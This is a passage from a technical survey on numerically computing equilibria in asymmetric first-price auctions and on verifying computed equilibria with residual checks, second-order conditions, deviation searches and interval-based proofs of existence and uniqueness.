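$$(v-b)\,F_j(\phi_j(b))$$

from a bid of $b$. A slightly higher bid wins more often but costs more after every win. The two effects balance when $(v-b)\,f_j(\phi_j)\,\phi_j' = F_j(\phi_j)$, where $f_j$ is the density of $F_j$. In equilibrium the value of a bidder who bids $b$ is $\phi_i(b)$, and substituting this for $v$ gives

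$$\phi_j'(b) = \frac{F_j(\phi_j(b))}{f_j(\phi_j(b))\,\big(\phi_i(b) - b\big)}.$$

There is one such equation for each bidder, and each contains both functions.

If the two bidders' values run from zero to $\bar v_1$ and $\bar v_2$, the boundary conditions are $\phi_1(0) = \phi_2(0) = 0$, $\phi_1(\bar b) = \bar v_1$ and $\phi_2(\bar b) = \bar v_2$. Both bidders have the same highest bid $\bar b$, because anyone who bid above the rival's maximum could bid a little less and still be sure of winning. With three or more bidders, the highest bids can differ. For example, two bidders with values up to 10 will often bid more than a third bidder whose value never exceeds 1.

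The equations are hard to solve for two reasons. The upper end of the interval, $\bar b$, is itself an unknown. At the lower end, the right-hand side is 0/0, so a solver that starts there cannot compute the first slope.

### A case with a known answer

Let bidder 1's value be uniform on $[0,1]$ and bidder 2's uniform on $[0,2]$. The equations become

$$\phi_1' = \frac{\phi_1}{\phi_2 - b}, \qquad \phi_2' = \frac{\phi_2}{\phi_1 - b}.$$

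Clearing the fractions and adding the two equations gives $(\phi_1\phi_2)' = \big(b(\phi_1+\phi_2)\big)'$, so $\phi_1\phi_2 - b(\phi_1+\phi_2)$ is a constant, $C$. The bottom conditions make $C$ zero. At the top, $1 \times 2 = \bar b\,(1+2)$, so the highest bid is $2/3$. The full solution is

$$\phi_i(b) = \frac{2b}{1+k_i b^2}, \qquad k_1 = \tfrac34,\quad k_2 = -\tfrac34.$$

Bidder 1 bids 0.4 at a value of 0.714, while bidder 2 bids 0.4 at a value of 0.909. Bidder 1, the weaker bidder, bids closer to their value and so sometimes wins against a rival who values the object more. For example, bidder 1 bids 0.426 at a value of 0.75, which beats bidder 2's bid of 0.397 at a value of 0.9.

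Anyone who writes an auction solver can first test it on this case by comparing both full curves with the formula. Comparing only the highest bid is not enough, because the most common method computes it very accurately but gets the lowest bids wrong.

### Backward shooting

Marshall, Meurer and colleagues (1994), in *Numerical Analysis of Asymmetric First Price Auctions*, avoid the 0/0 by starting at the top. Their method is a loop:

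1. Guess the highest bid $\bar b$.
2. Set both inverse bid functions to their known top values there.
3. Follow the differential equations down towards a bid of zero.
4. See how far the curves miss the condition at the bottom, correct the guess and start again.

In the test case the equations can be solved exactly for any guess, because a wrong guess just makes $C = 2 - 3\bar b$ differ from zero. The outcomes are:

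| Guess of $\bar b$ | Result of following the equations down |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | reaches a bid of 0 with $\phi_1 = 0.418$, $\phi_2 = 0.478$ |
| 0.66 | reaches a bid of 0 with $\phi_1 = 0.140$, $\phi_2 = 0.142$ |
| 0.666 | reaches a bid of 0 with $\phi_1 = \phi_2 = 0.045$ |
| 0.667 | breaks down at a bid of 0.032 |
| 0.67 | breaks down at a bid of 0.10 |
| 0.70 | breaks down at a bid of 0.32 |

The computation breaks down where both values have fallen to the bid, because the equations then divide by zero. Which of the two kinds of failure occurs shows whether the guess was too low or too high, so bisection can converge to 2/3.

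Marshall and colleagues studied collusion among five bidders with values uniform on $[0,1]$, some of whom form a coalition that submits a single bid. To make the calculation more stable, they solved for the ratio of value to bid, $\phi_i(b)/b$. They cut the interval into 10,000 pieces and used a fifth-order Taylor polynomial on each. One run took about five seconds on a 1990s PC, and 10 to 20 runs gave the highest bid to between six and eight digits. The highest bid is 0.70769 when a coalition of three faces a coalition of two. For two coalitions, the program's highest bid agreed with an exact formula to eight digits. For five bidders acting separately, the program returned 0.80000000, which matches the formula for identical bidders.

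When four of the five bidders collude, the seller's expected revenue is 0.506 in a first-price auction and 0.467 in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. Gayle (2005) extended the program to any number of bidders and to auctions with a reserve price, the lowest price the seller will accept.

### Why the method is unstable

The table shows that the error at the bottom shrinks only with the square root of the error at the top. Guessing 0.666 instead of 0.66 brings the guess ten times closer to 2/3 but cuts the error at the bottom only by a factor of about three. Rounding errors on the way down grow the same way. Marshall and colleagues saw this near a bid of zero, so they kept the computed curve down to the point where it came closest to its known limiting slope, and used the limiting slope below that.

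Fibich and Gavish (2011), in *Numerical simulations of asymmetric first-price auctions*, show that backward shooting is unstable, that no change to the backward solver can fix this, and that the instability worsens as the number of bidders grows.

The case of $n$ identical bidders with uniform values shows why. A small error $e$ in the inverse bid function follows

$$e' = -\frac{n-1}{b}\,e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e \propto b^{-(n-1)}.$$

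Each time the bid falls by a factor of ten, the error grows tenfold with two bidders and a billionfold with ten. If the error at the highest bid is $10^{-16}$, about the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic, the solution becomes useless for bids below about 0.03 with ten bidders and below about 0.7 with a hundred. The equations themselves cause this growth, so a smaller step size does not help.

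Solving upwards from zero shrinks the same errors, but the starting point does not determine the solution. In the test case, $2b/(1+kb^2)$ and $2b/(1-kb^2)$ solve the equations for every $k$. All these pairs start at zero with slope 2, so the starting conditions do not identify the correct value, $k = 3/4$. Marshall and colleagues found that their forward solutions always followed a straight line, which never meets the conditions at the top.

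Fibich and Gavish's later paper, *Asymmetric First-Price Auctions*, treats the bottom of the bid range as a saddle point, a point that paths approach from a few directions and move away from in all others. A forward solver can leave the saddle along one of those few directions. With two types of bidder and power-law values (which include uniform values), it needs no search. In the test case, multiplying all bids and values by the same number gives another solution of the equations, so the solver can take $k = 1$ and follow the curves up until $\phi_2$ is twice $\phi_1$. This happens at a bid of 0.577, where $\phi_1 = 0.866$. Dividing all bids and values by 0.866 gives a highest bid of 0.667.

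### Solving for the whole curve at once

Fibich and Gavish's 2011 remedy is a boundary-value method. It solves for the function's values at all grid points together, with the conditions at both ends imposed throughout, so errors do not build up as they can when a solver marches from one end to the other.

The unknown highest bid can be dealt with by a change of variable. Let bidder 1's value $v$ be the running variable, and let $b(v)$ be the bid at that value and $w(v)$ the value at which bidder 2 makes the same bid. The test case becomes

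$$b' = \frac{w-b}{v}, \qquad w' = \frac{w\,(w-b)}{v\,(v-b)},$$

with $b(0) = w(0) = 0$ and $w(1) = 2$. The interval is now fixed, and the highest bid is simply $b(1)$. Gavish, in *Codes for asymmetric first-price auctions*, provides Matlab programs that solve the two-bidder problem by fixed-point iteration or by Newton's method. With the boundary-value method, Fibich and Gavish computed auctions with hundreds of bidders.

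Another approach is to write each inverse bid function as a polynomial and choose the coefficients, together with $\bar b$, so that the equations hold as closely as possible at selected bids. Low-order polynomials are easy to fit, but they can satisfy every imposed condition and still be wrong. In the test case, setting $\phi_i = 2b + c_i b^3$ and requiring both top conditions and both differential equations to hold exactly at $\bar b$ gives $4\bar b^2 - 12\bar b + 6 = 0$, and so $\bar b = 0.634$, which is five per cent too low. The error shows up only at other bids. At 0.4, the slope of $\phi_1$ is 1.50, while the differential equation requires 1.25.

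Theory can help detect such errors. For some pairs of distributions, economists have proved that the two bid functions must cross. Hubbard, Kirkegaard and Paarsch (2013), in *Using Economic Theory to Guide Numerical Analysis*, recommend plotting the bidders' relative expected payoffs to check whether an approximate solution is consistent with such results. They also warn that low-order polynomials may not be flexible enough to cross where they should.

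### A grid of bids

Real auctions accept bids only in steps, such as whole cents. With a finite list of bids, a strategy is a step function, and the unknowns are the values at which a bidder moves up to the next bid. At each of these cutoffs the bidder is indifferent between two neighbouring bids, so the cutoffs solve ordinary equations instead of differential ones.

Suppose two identical bidders have values uniform on $[0,1]$, can bid 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and settle ties by a coin toss. We start by guessing that a bidder with value 1 earns 0.5. A bid of 0.6 can earn at most 0.4, so the top bid must be 0.4. It earns 0.5 if the bidders use it for values above 2/3, since $0.6 \times (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.5$. A bidder with value 2/3 must be indifferent between 0.4 and 0.2, which puts the next cutoff at 2/7. A bidder with value 2/7 must be indifferent between 0.2 and 0, which puts the last cutoff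 at exactly 0. The last cutoff should be 0, so the guess was right. A guess of 0.52 puts it at 0.114, with no bid assigned to lower values, and a guess of 0.48 puts it below zero.

*Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an algorithm for any number of identical bidders and almost any value distribution. It computes the cutoffs from the top down, using bisection on the top bidder's payoff. It is the first efficient algorithm for identical bidders with a grid of bids, and its running time grows only with the number of correct digits required. When bidders differ, researchers have proved the problem hard only under extra complications, such as correlated values or unusual tie-breaking rules.

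*Numerical Solution of Asymmetric Auctions* (Au, Banks and Guo, 2021) also solves such auctions by looking for the points where a bidder is indifferent between bids. As the grid of bids becomes finer, the solutions converge to the equilibrium of the auction with continuous bids. The proof assumes that the highest bid is known, so it does not remove the difficulty that this unknown bid causes for the shooting method.

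Restricting values to a grid can change the kind of equilibrium that exists. Heymann and Mertikopoulos, in *A heuristic for estimating Nash equilibria in first-price auctions with correlated values*, give an example in which each of two bidders has a value of 0 or 1 with equal probability. In equilibrium, a bidder with value 1 must randomise, bidding at most $b$ with probability $1/(1-b) - 1$ for $b$ up to one half. Every bid in that range then has an expected payoff of 0.5. A program that looked for a single best bid at each value would never converge.

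### Learning methods

All the methods so far use the structure of the first-price auction, but learning methods depend on it less. They simulate bidders who repeatedly adjust their strategies to increase their payoffs, and they can be applied to auctions that sell several objects or in which bidders' values are related.

*Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner, 2022) places both values and bids on grids, usually of 64 points each. A strategy is a table $s$ whose entry $s_{kl}$ is the probability of having value $k$ and bidding $l$, so the value distribution fixes the row totals. A bidder's expected payoff is the sum of the entries $s_{kl}$, each multiplied by a number $c_{kl}$ that depends on the opponents' strategies but not on $s$. In each round of the main version, called simultaneous online dual averaging, every bidder multiplies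 each entry by $\exp(\eta\,c_{kl})$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the rows to their fixed totals. This shifts probability toward the bids that earn more at each value.

Because the payoff is linear, the gain from deviating within the grid is also easy to compute. For each value, the best response puts all its probability on the bid with the highest $c_{kl}$. The program stops when no bidder can improve their payoff by more than 0.01 per cent, or after 1,000 rounds. Strategies form an epsilon-equilibrium when no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating.

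Neural networks can represent a strategy without a grid. In *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions* (2021), each bidder has a network that takes the bidder's value and returns a bid, and all the networks are trained at once. Ordinary gradients don't work for this training, because in a single simulated auction a winner who bids slightly more just pays more, and a loser who bids slightly more still loses. The gradient therefore never favours a higher bid, even where a higher bid would win more often on average. The paper's method, neural pseudogradient ascent, uses an approximate gradient instead. *Enabling First-Order Gradient-Based Learning for Equilibrium Computation in Markets* (2023) changes the auction, giving losing bidders a small share of the object at a small price so that ordinary gradients become informative.

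Bichler and colleagues tested both approaches on two auctions with known solutions. In one, three bidders compete for an object whose value is unknown but the same for all of them. In the other, two bidders receive correlated signals. The payoff loss is the share of the equilibrium payoff that a bidder loses by using the computed strategy while the others play the exact equilibrium. The bid error is the root mean squared difference between the computed and exact bids.

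| Method | Common value: payoff loss | Bid error | Time | Correlated signals: payoff loss | Bid error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual averaging | 0.007 | 0.034 | 10–13 min | 0.002 | 0.014 | 15–16 s |
| Projected gradient | 0.003 | 0.018 | 7–9 s | 0.002 | 0.014 | 11 s |
| Frank–Wolfe | 0.000 | 0.196 | 2–14 min | 0.004 | 0.020 | 11 s |
| Fictitious play | 0.000 | 0.439 | 9–14 min | 0.005 | 0.025 | 12–13 s |
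| Neural network | 0.000 | 0.009 | 15 min | 0.002 | 0.018 | 15 min |

The first four methods work on the grid and differ in their update rule. Under fictitious play, for example, each bidder responds to the opponents' average past behaviour. In the common-value auction, fictitious play loses almost no payoff, although its bids are off by 0.439 on average and no exact bid exceeds 1. Bichler and colleagues attribute a similar result for Frank–Wolfe to large errors at low signals, where bidders seldom win and mistakes barely reduce their payoff. A negligible payoff loss is therefore weak evidence that the bid function is correct.

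Heymann and Mertikopoulos use a variant of fictitious play for correlated values. After 100,000 rounds in their two-value example, the largest possible gain from deviating had fallen to 0.00008. In ten randomly generated auctions, it ranged from 0.0005 to 0.014.

Theorems about these methods have so far been conditional. Bichler and colleagues prove that an approximate equilibrium on the grid is also an approximate equilibrium of the continuous single-object auction, with an extra error proportional to the grid spacing. They also show that if dual averaging converges, the limit is an equilibrium of the grid game. This second result requires step sizes that shrink faster than those in the reported runs, and a finite run cannot prove convergence.

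Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Learning Algorithms in Bayesian Auction Games*, tried to explain why these methods converge. They checked monotonicity, a counterpart for games of concavity in ordinary maximisation, and the weaker Minty condition, under which the payoff slope never points away from the equilibrium. Both fail in the first-price auction, even with two bidders and uniform values. In a simplified version with two-piece linear bid functions, learning reached the equilibrium from every starting point, though it sometimes moved away for a while. They did prove that if a gradient method converges to a strictly increasing bid function whose slope is bounded away from zero, that function is the equilibrium.

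Standard theory guarantees only that the average behaviour of such learners approaches a set of outcomes called coarse correlated equilibria, in which bids may be correlated. In some first-price auctions this set stays large however fine the grid. Bürgermeister and colleagues define a smaller set that fits gradient learning and find that in many auctions it shrinks towards the single equilibrium as the grid becomes finer. Their result comes closer to an explanation, but a full proof of convergence is still missing.

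### Is the equilibrium unique?

Heymann and Mertikopoulos describe it as well known that a first-price auction of one object has exactly one equilibrium without randomisation, under mild assumptions, when each bidder's values fill an interval. Marshall and colleagues credit Lebrun, and separately Maskin and Riley, with proving this for two bidders who differ.

Marshall and colleagues had no such proof for a coalition facing several independent bidders, so they searched numerically. Only one value of the highest bid, $\bar b$, met all the conditions, to an accuracy between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-9}$. Every candidate equilibrium corresponds to one value of $\bar b$, so searching over that single number covers them all. This is much stronger evidence of uniqueness than running a solver from scattered starting points. The search assumes that the independent bidders all use the same bid function,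 so it could not find an equilibrium in which they use different ones.

Other auction formats can have many equilibria. In a second-price auction with values between 0 and 1, one bidder can bid 1 and everyone else 0, and nobody gains by changing their bid. Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner also test an auction in which two suppliers compete for a contract that the buyer may split. In one equilibrium, a single supplier wins the whole contract. In a continuum of others, each supplier wins half at a high price.

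## How can you tell that a computed point is an equilibrium?

A solver stops when its numbers settle or when the equations nearly hold, and either can happen at a point that is not an equilibrium. The point may solve the equations poorly, which the residual measures. It may solve them but minimize a player's payoff, which the second-order condition detects. A strategy far from the computed one may give a player a higher payoff, so a third check searches all strategies for profitable deviations. The equations may also nearly hold at a point with no exact solution nearby, so a fourth check tests whether one exists.

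### The residual

Checking the residual catches a solver that stopped too early or ran off course, provided that the residual is in sensible units.

The single seller under logit demand has a unit cost of 1 and a best price of 4. At a price of 30 almost nobody buys, so the slope of profit is about $-3 \times 10^{-10}$, and a program that tests for a zero slope with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ accepts 30 as a solution. Profit per consumer is practically zero there, compared with 2 at the best price. If the program instead tests the equivalent condition $(p-1)(1-s(p)) - 1 = 0$, the residual at a price of 30 is 28, so it rejects that price.

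The entry game does not have this problem, because its residual is the difference between two probabilities. A residual of 0.001 means a firm's entry probability is 0.1 percentage points from its best response.

### The second-order condition

A payoff has zero slope at a trough as well as at a peak. Suppose the two Cournot firms face the price $10 - q_1 - q_2$, and each has a unit cost of $12 - 2q$ for outputs up to 5, so that larger output is cheaper per unit. Firm 1's profit is

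$$(q_1 - q_2 - 2)\,q_1,$$

and its slope in $q_1$ is $2q_1 - q_2 - 2$. At $q_1 = q_2 = 2$ both slopes are exactly zero, so the residual is zero. The second derivative is $+2$, however, which means that each firm has found its worst output. Each loses 4, although it could earn 0 by producing nothing and 5 by producing 5 units.

Ratliff, Burden and Sastry (2014) give the general rule in *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games*. A point is a local equilibrium if each player's payoff has zero slope and a negative second derivative in that player's own strategy, because then no player gains from a small change in their own strategy. When a strategy consists of several numbers, the matrix of second derivatives must be negative definite, so that the payoff curves downwards in every direction. Checking these conditions takes little computation because they need only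 the derivatives at one point.

### A search for profitable deviations

A local equilibrium may not be an equilibrium, because a player may still gain from a large move. In the original Cournot game, where each unit costs 1, both firms make 3 units and earn 9. If each firm must also pay a fixed cost of 10 when it produces anything, the slopes at (3, 3) are still zero and the second derivatives are still negative, but each firm loses 1 and would do better to produce nothing. In equilibrium, one firm produces 4.5 units and earns 10.25, and the other stays out. A price-setting (Bertrand) game discussed later has several solutions of its first-order conditions, and most of them fail the second-order or the deviation check.

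In a game with finitely many actions, the search for a profitable deviation is exact. The payoff from a lottery over actions is an average of the payoffs from those actions, so no lottery has a higher payoff than the best single action. A program therefore only needs to compute what the player would earn from each action against the other players' strategies and subtract what the player earns now.

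When a strategy is continuous, the program has to search a range of values for profitable deviations. Against a rival making 3 units, a Cournot firm without fixed costs earns $(6-q)\,q$, whose slope stays between −6 and 6 for outputs from 0 to 6. A grid with steps of 0.01 can therefore miss at most $6 \times 0.005 = 0.03$ of profit. Without such a bound, checking the grid points doesn't limit how much the firm could earn between them. The fixed cost makes profit jump at zero, so a grid starting at 0.01 would miss the only profitable deviation, which is to produce nothing. When strategies have many dimensions, a full search is rarely possible, and Ratliff and colleagues call the task "generally intractable" when payoffs can have several peaks.

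The largest gain that a complete search finds is the $\epsilon$ for which the point is an epsilon-equilibrium.

### A false solution in the entry game

When $a_1 = 3.43$, $a_2 = 2.57$ and $d = 6$, firm 1's best response to 0.789 is 0.2135, and firm 2's best response to 0.211 is 0.7865. The point (0.211, 0.789) therefore satisfies both best-response equations to within 0.0025. The second-order condition also holds, because each firm's payoff in this game has a single peak.

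The gains from deviating are even smaller than the residuals. Firm 1 enters when its shock is above 1.319, while its best cutoff is 1.304. The mistake matters only for shocks between these two numbers, which are rare, and then the firm loses at most 0.015. On average, firm 1 would gain 0.000019 by switching to its best cutoff, which is less than 0.01 per cent of its expected payoff of 0.24. Firm 2 would gain the same amount. The gain from correcting a small mistake shrinks with the square of the mistake, so a tiny gain is weaker evidence of an equilibrium than a tiny residual.

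The game nevertheless has only one equilibrium, at about (0.961, 0.039). To prove this, write $q = 1 - p_2$ and $g(x) = L(6x - 2.57)$. Because $a_1 + a_2 = d$, the two equilibrium equations become $p_1 = g(q)$ and $q = g(p_1)$. The function $g$ is increasing. If $q$ were larger than $p_1$, then $g(q)$ would be larger than $g(p_1)$, which means $p_1 > q$, a contradiction. The opposite case fails in the same way, so $q = p_1$, and only one equation remains:

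$$f(p) = p - L(6p - 2.57) = 0, \qquad p_1 = p,\; p_2 = 1 - p.$$

At $p = 0$ the function $f$ is −0.071. It rises to −0.0025 at $p = 0.209$, falls to −0.141 at $p = 0.648$, then rises again and crosses zero once, at $p = 0.9606$. The false solution is at the first peak, where $f$ almost reaches zero.

A small change in the parameters lifts that peak above zero. With $a_1 = 3.41$ and $a_2 = 2.59$, the game has two more equilibria, at (0.190, 0.810) and (0.234, 0.766). As $a_2$ falls and $a_1$ rises by the same amount, these two approach each other, meet in a fold at $a_2 = 2.5849$, and vanish. The point (0.211, 0.789) is near where they met, but it is not an equilibrium because the original parameters are just past the fold.

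A search that accepted residuals up to 0.01 would report two equilibria in a game that has one. Best-response iteration can also be misleading, because near the false solution each round changes the probabilities by only about 0.0025, so the process seems to have converged. A stricter tolerance reduces the problem without removing it. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ add up to 6, the smallest residual near the false solution is one sixth of the distance between $a_2$ and the fold at 2.5849. With a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, a program still accepts a false solution if $a_2$ is less than $6 \times 10^{-6}$ below the fold.

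### How far an epsilon-equilibrium can be from an equilibrium

Blum, Shelton and Koller (2011), in *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games*, point out that finding an epsilon-equilibrium does not necessarily help you find an exact equilibrium, because there may be none nearby. The entry game is a mild case of this problem.

Etessami and Yannakakis (2010) distinguish two kinds of approximation in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*. Weak approximation means finding a point that a mapping moves only slightly, so that the residual is small. Strong approximation means finding a point close to a true fixed point. For the mapping that Nash used in his existence proof, weak approximation amounts to finding an epsilon-equilibrium. A point close enough to an equilibrium is always an epsilon-equilibrium, but an epsilon-equilibrium can be far from any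 equilibrium, even when epsilon is small.

Etessami and Yannakakis construct games whose payoffs force certain equilibrium probabilities to equal sums, products or quotients of others. Squaring one half $n$ times gives $1/2^{2^n}$, so a modest number of strategies can produce extremely small numbers. The last player earns 1 for matching player 1's action and 0 otherwise, and player 1 plays two particular actions with probabilities produced by the calculation. In equilibrium, the last player always picks the likelier of the two. If the probabilities differ by a minute amount, the last player loses almost no payoff by picking the less likely one, but their strategy is then as far from the equilibrium as it can be. This happens in games with three players and a single equilibrium, even though $\epsilon$ is doubly exponentially small, meaning that the number of digits needed to write it down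 grows exponentially with the size of the game.

Finding an epsilon-equilibrium belongs to PPAD, the class of problems solvable by following a path, possibly a very long one, from a known start to its end. With three or more players, finding a point near an exact equilibrium belongs to a class called FIXP and appears much harder. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (Yannakakis, 2008) surveys both classes. Etessami and Yannakakis show that estimating one probability in a game's only equilibrium, even to within an error of just under one half, is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number. That problem has been a well-known obstacle in numerical computation since the 1970s.

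In two-player games, by contrast, for any desired distance there is an $\epsilon$ with a manageable number of digits such that every $\epsilon$-equilibrium lies within that distance of an exact equilibrium.

Even a rough approximation to an equilibrium is hard to guarantee quickly. For two-player games with payoffs between 0 and 1, the best known polynomial-time guarantee is that neither player can gain more than about 0.3095 by changing strategy alone. Li and Li (2026) proved it in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, using OpenAI's Codex to develop the algorithm and proof. Solvers often do far better on particular games, as the auction results show, but nobody has proved that they do so on every game.

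Extra structure, such as that of a potential game, does not necessarily help. In a potential game, whenever one player changes strategy, a single function of all the strategies changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*, construct potential games with $4n+1$ players and two actions each, then require every player to use each action with at least some small probability. Even when that minimum is only $1/2^{2^n}$, the altered game has an equilibrium in which some player's probability of choosing an action differs by one half from its value in any equilibrium of the original game. With 41 players, the minimum is below $10^{-308}$.

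Their argument starts from a function to minimise, with every variable between 0 and 1:

$$4\big(x_1 - \tfrac12\big)^2 + \sum_{k=2}^{n-1}\big(x_k - x_{k-1}^2\big)^2 - x_{n-1}x_n.$$

The first terms push the variables towards 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on. At the point with these values and $x_n = 0$, every slope is zero except the one in $x_n$, which is $-x_{n-1}$. With seven variables that slope is about $-2 \times 10^{-10}$, so the point passes any ordinary residual check. But $x_{n-1}$ is positive at every exact solution, so $x_n$ must be 1. With thirteen variables, $x_{12}$ is $2^{-2048}$, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed residual is then exactly zero, even though the last variable is 0 instead of 1.

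The same problem arises in models of whole economies over time, where a computed solution consists of prices and allocations. Kubler and Schmedders (2005), in *Approximate Versus Exact Equilibria in Dynamic Economies*, give a simple example where an approximate equilibrium is very far from any exact one. Kubler (2011), in *Verifying Competitive Equilibria in Dynamic Economies*, shows that this can happen for arbitrarily small $\epsilon$, and concludes that one cannot judge how good an approximation is from the errors in market clearing and in individuals' optimality conditions.

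These results concern whole families of games. For any single game with a continuous mapping, some tolerance is strict enough to guarantee that a point is near an equilibrium. In the entry game above, every point with residuals below 0.0024 lies within 0.004 of the true equilibrium. But the researcher does not know this threshold in advance and has to work it out for each game.

### Is an epsilon-equilibrium good enough?

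An epsilon-equilibrium can be a reasonable prediction in its own right. Etessami and Yannakakis note that it has an economic meaning, because the players have little reason to change strategies. In the entry example, if changing plans costs each firm more than 0.00002, both will stay at (0.211, 0.789).

Kubler and Schmedders also defend an approximate equilibrium by reading it as the exact equilibrium of a nearby economy, with slightly different preferences and endowments. In the entry example, the false solution is an exact equilibrium if $a_1 = 3.4151$ and $a_2 = 2.5849$, a change of only 0.015 in each parameter. A researcher who estimates these parameters from data will rarely know them that precisely.

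The defence justifies using the computed point as a prediction, but not claiming how many equilibria there are. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, every point with $p_1$ between 0.17 and 0.25 and $p_2 = 1 - p_1$ is an epsilon-equilibrium. These points form a continuum, so counting them is meaningless, and a claim that an equilibrium is unique requires exact solutions. The choice of point also affects the conclusion, since firm 1 enters 21 per cent of the time at the false solution and 96 per cent of the time at the true one.

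### Proving that a solution lies nearby

If the best-response mapping is a contraction with factor $\beta < 1$, the residual does bound the distance. Let $x$ be the computed point, $x^*$ the equilibrium and $F$ the mapping. Then

$$|x - x^*| \le |x - F(x)| + |F(x) - F(x^*)| \le |x - F(x)| + \beta\,|x - x^*|,$$

so the distance is at most the residual divided by $1 - \beta$. In the entry game with $a_1 = a_2 = 1$ and $d = 1$, the factor is 1/4. The guess 0.6 for both firms has a residual of 0.0013, so the equilibrium is within 0.0018 of it. With $d = 6$, the best responses can be too steep for this argument.

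A Newton–Kantorovich test repairs this by replacing the mapping with one that is almost flat near the solution. For one equation $f(p) = 0$, pick a number $A$ close to $1/f'$ at the computed point $\bar p$, and use the mapping $p - A f(p)$. It leaves a point in place exactly when $f$ is zero there. Hénot and Takayasu (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Proofs in Dynamical Systems*, state the test with two numbers:

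- $Y$ is at least $|A f(\bar p)|$, the distance that the mapping moves $\bar p$.
- $Z$ is at least $|1 - A f'(p)|$ for every $p$ within a chosen distance $R$ of $\bar p$.

If $Z < 1$ and $Y/(1-Z) \le R$, there is exactly one solution within $Y/(1-Z)$ of $\bar p$, and no other within $R$.

In the entry example, take $\bar p = 0.96$, $A = 1.3$ and $R = 0.01$. Since $f(0.96) = -0.000456$, $|A f(0.96)|$ is about 0.000593, and we can take $Y = 0.0006$. Between 0.95 and 0.97 the slope of $f$ lies between 0.759 and 0.785, so $1 - 1.3f'$ lies between −0.021 and 0.014, and we can take $Z = 0.021$. Then $Y/(1-Z)$ is less than 0.00062. This proves that there is exactly one solution between 0.95 and 0.97, and that it lies within 0.00062 of 0.96.

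The interval test, named after Rudolf Krawczyk, uses the same ingredients but works on a whole box at once. Let $X$ be an interval with midpoint $m$, and compute

$$K(X) = m - A f(m) + \big(1 - A f'(X)\big)(X - m),$$

where $f'(X)$ is an interval that contains every slope of $f$ on $X$. If $K(X)$ lies strictly inside $X$, then $X$ contains exactly one solution, and that solution is in $K(X)$. If $K(X)$ and $X$ do not overlap, $X$ contains none. For $X = [0.95, 0.97]$ the first part is 0.96059, and the second is at most 0.00021 in size. So $K(X)$ lies within $[0.9603, 0.9609]$, well inside $X$. Repeating the step on the smaller interval narrows it further.

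For several unknowns, $f'$ becomes the Jacobian, $A$ an approximate inverse of it, and the interval a box with one side per unknown.

Rounding errors would invalidate the proof if a program computed $Y$ and $Z$ with ordinary arithmetic. Interval arithmetic avoids this by storing each number as a lower and an upper bound, and rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up after every operation. Only $Y$ and $Z$ need this treatment. Hénot and Takayasu find $\bar p$ and $A$ with ordinary arithmetic, because a bad guess can make the test fail but cannot make it prove something false. In their first example, a system of three equations from physics, the test proves that an exact solution lies within $8.3 \times 10^{-17}$ of the computed one.

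The test fails at the false solution. The slope of $f$ at 0.211 is −0.0075, so $A$ is about −134 and $Y$ is 0.33. Any solution could therefore be a third of the whole range away, and the slope changes far too much over that distance for $Z$ to stay below 1. A failed test does not rule out a solution, but bounds over an interval can. For $p$ between 0.210 and 0.212, $L(6p - 2.57)$ is at least 0.2124, which is larger than any $p$ in the interval, so the equation has no solution there.

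A point that passes this test still needs the earlier checks, because the test covers only the equations. For example, the Cournot point at which both firms make their worst choice passes easily, because its first-order conditions are linear and have exactly one solution.

Some true equilibria can never pass the Newton–Kantorovich test. Ratliff and colleagues describe two people in adjoining rooms who choose heating levels $u_1$ and $u_2$, at costs of $u_1^2/2 - u_1u_2$ and $u_2^2/2 - u_1u_2$. Each person's best response is to copy the other, so every point with $u_1 = u_2$ is an equilibrium. The Jacobian is singular at all of them, so the test cannot single one out. If the first person's cost changes to $u_1^2/2 - 1.001\,u_1u_2$, only (0, 0) remains an equilibrium. At (10, 10), the first person could then lower their cost by only 0.00005 by deviating, and the second could not lower theirs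 at all. The test gives a radius of 10 for this linear system, which is exactly the distance to the equilibrium in each coordinate.

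## When does theory guarantee a single equilibrium, and can a computer check the condition?

The Newton–Kantorovich test can show that no second solution lies close to a computed one, but other equilibria may exist further away. Ruling them out requires a condition on the whole strategy space. Economists mainly use four: a contraction condition on best responses, Rosen's diagonal strict concavity, the P-matrix condition and the index argument. In the entry game, where $p_i = L(a_i - d\,p_j)$ and $d$ is positive, all four give the same threshold, $d = 4$.

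A game can have several equilibria even when each player has a single best response to whatever the others do, because the best-response curves may cross more than once (Cachon and Netessine, 2012, *Game Theory in Supply Chain Analysis*). With $a_1 = a_2 = 3$ and $d = 6$, each firm has exactly one best response to every probability, but the two curves cross three times.

### Best responses that form a contraction

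A contraction with factor $\beta < 1$ has at most one fixed point. If $x$ and $y$ are both equilibria, the mapping leaves each unchanged, so the contraction inequality becomes $|x - y| \le \beta\,|x - y|$. Since $\beta < 1$, this holds only if $x = y$.

The steepest best response determines $\beta$. Cachon and Netessine obtain the slope directly from the second derivatives of the payoff:

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{BR}_i}{d x_j} = -\frac{\partial^2 u_i/\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}{\partial^2 u_i/\partial x_i^2}.$$

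For two Cournot firms with linear demand, this gives $-\tfrac12$. In the entry game the factor is $d/4$, so there is exactly one equilibrium for any $d$ below 4, whatever $a_1$ and $a_2$ are. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games* (Blevins and Jeong, 2026) gives the same bound for static two-player games with logistic shocks.

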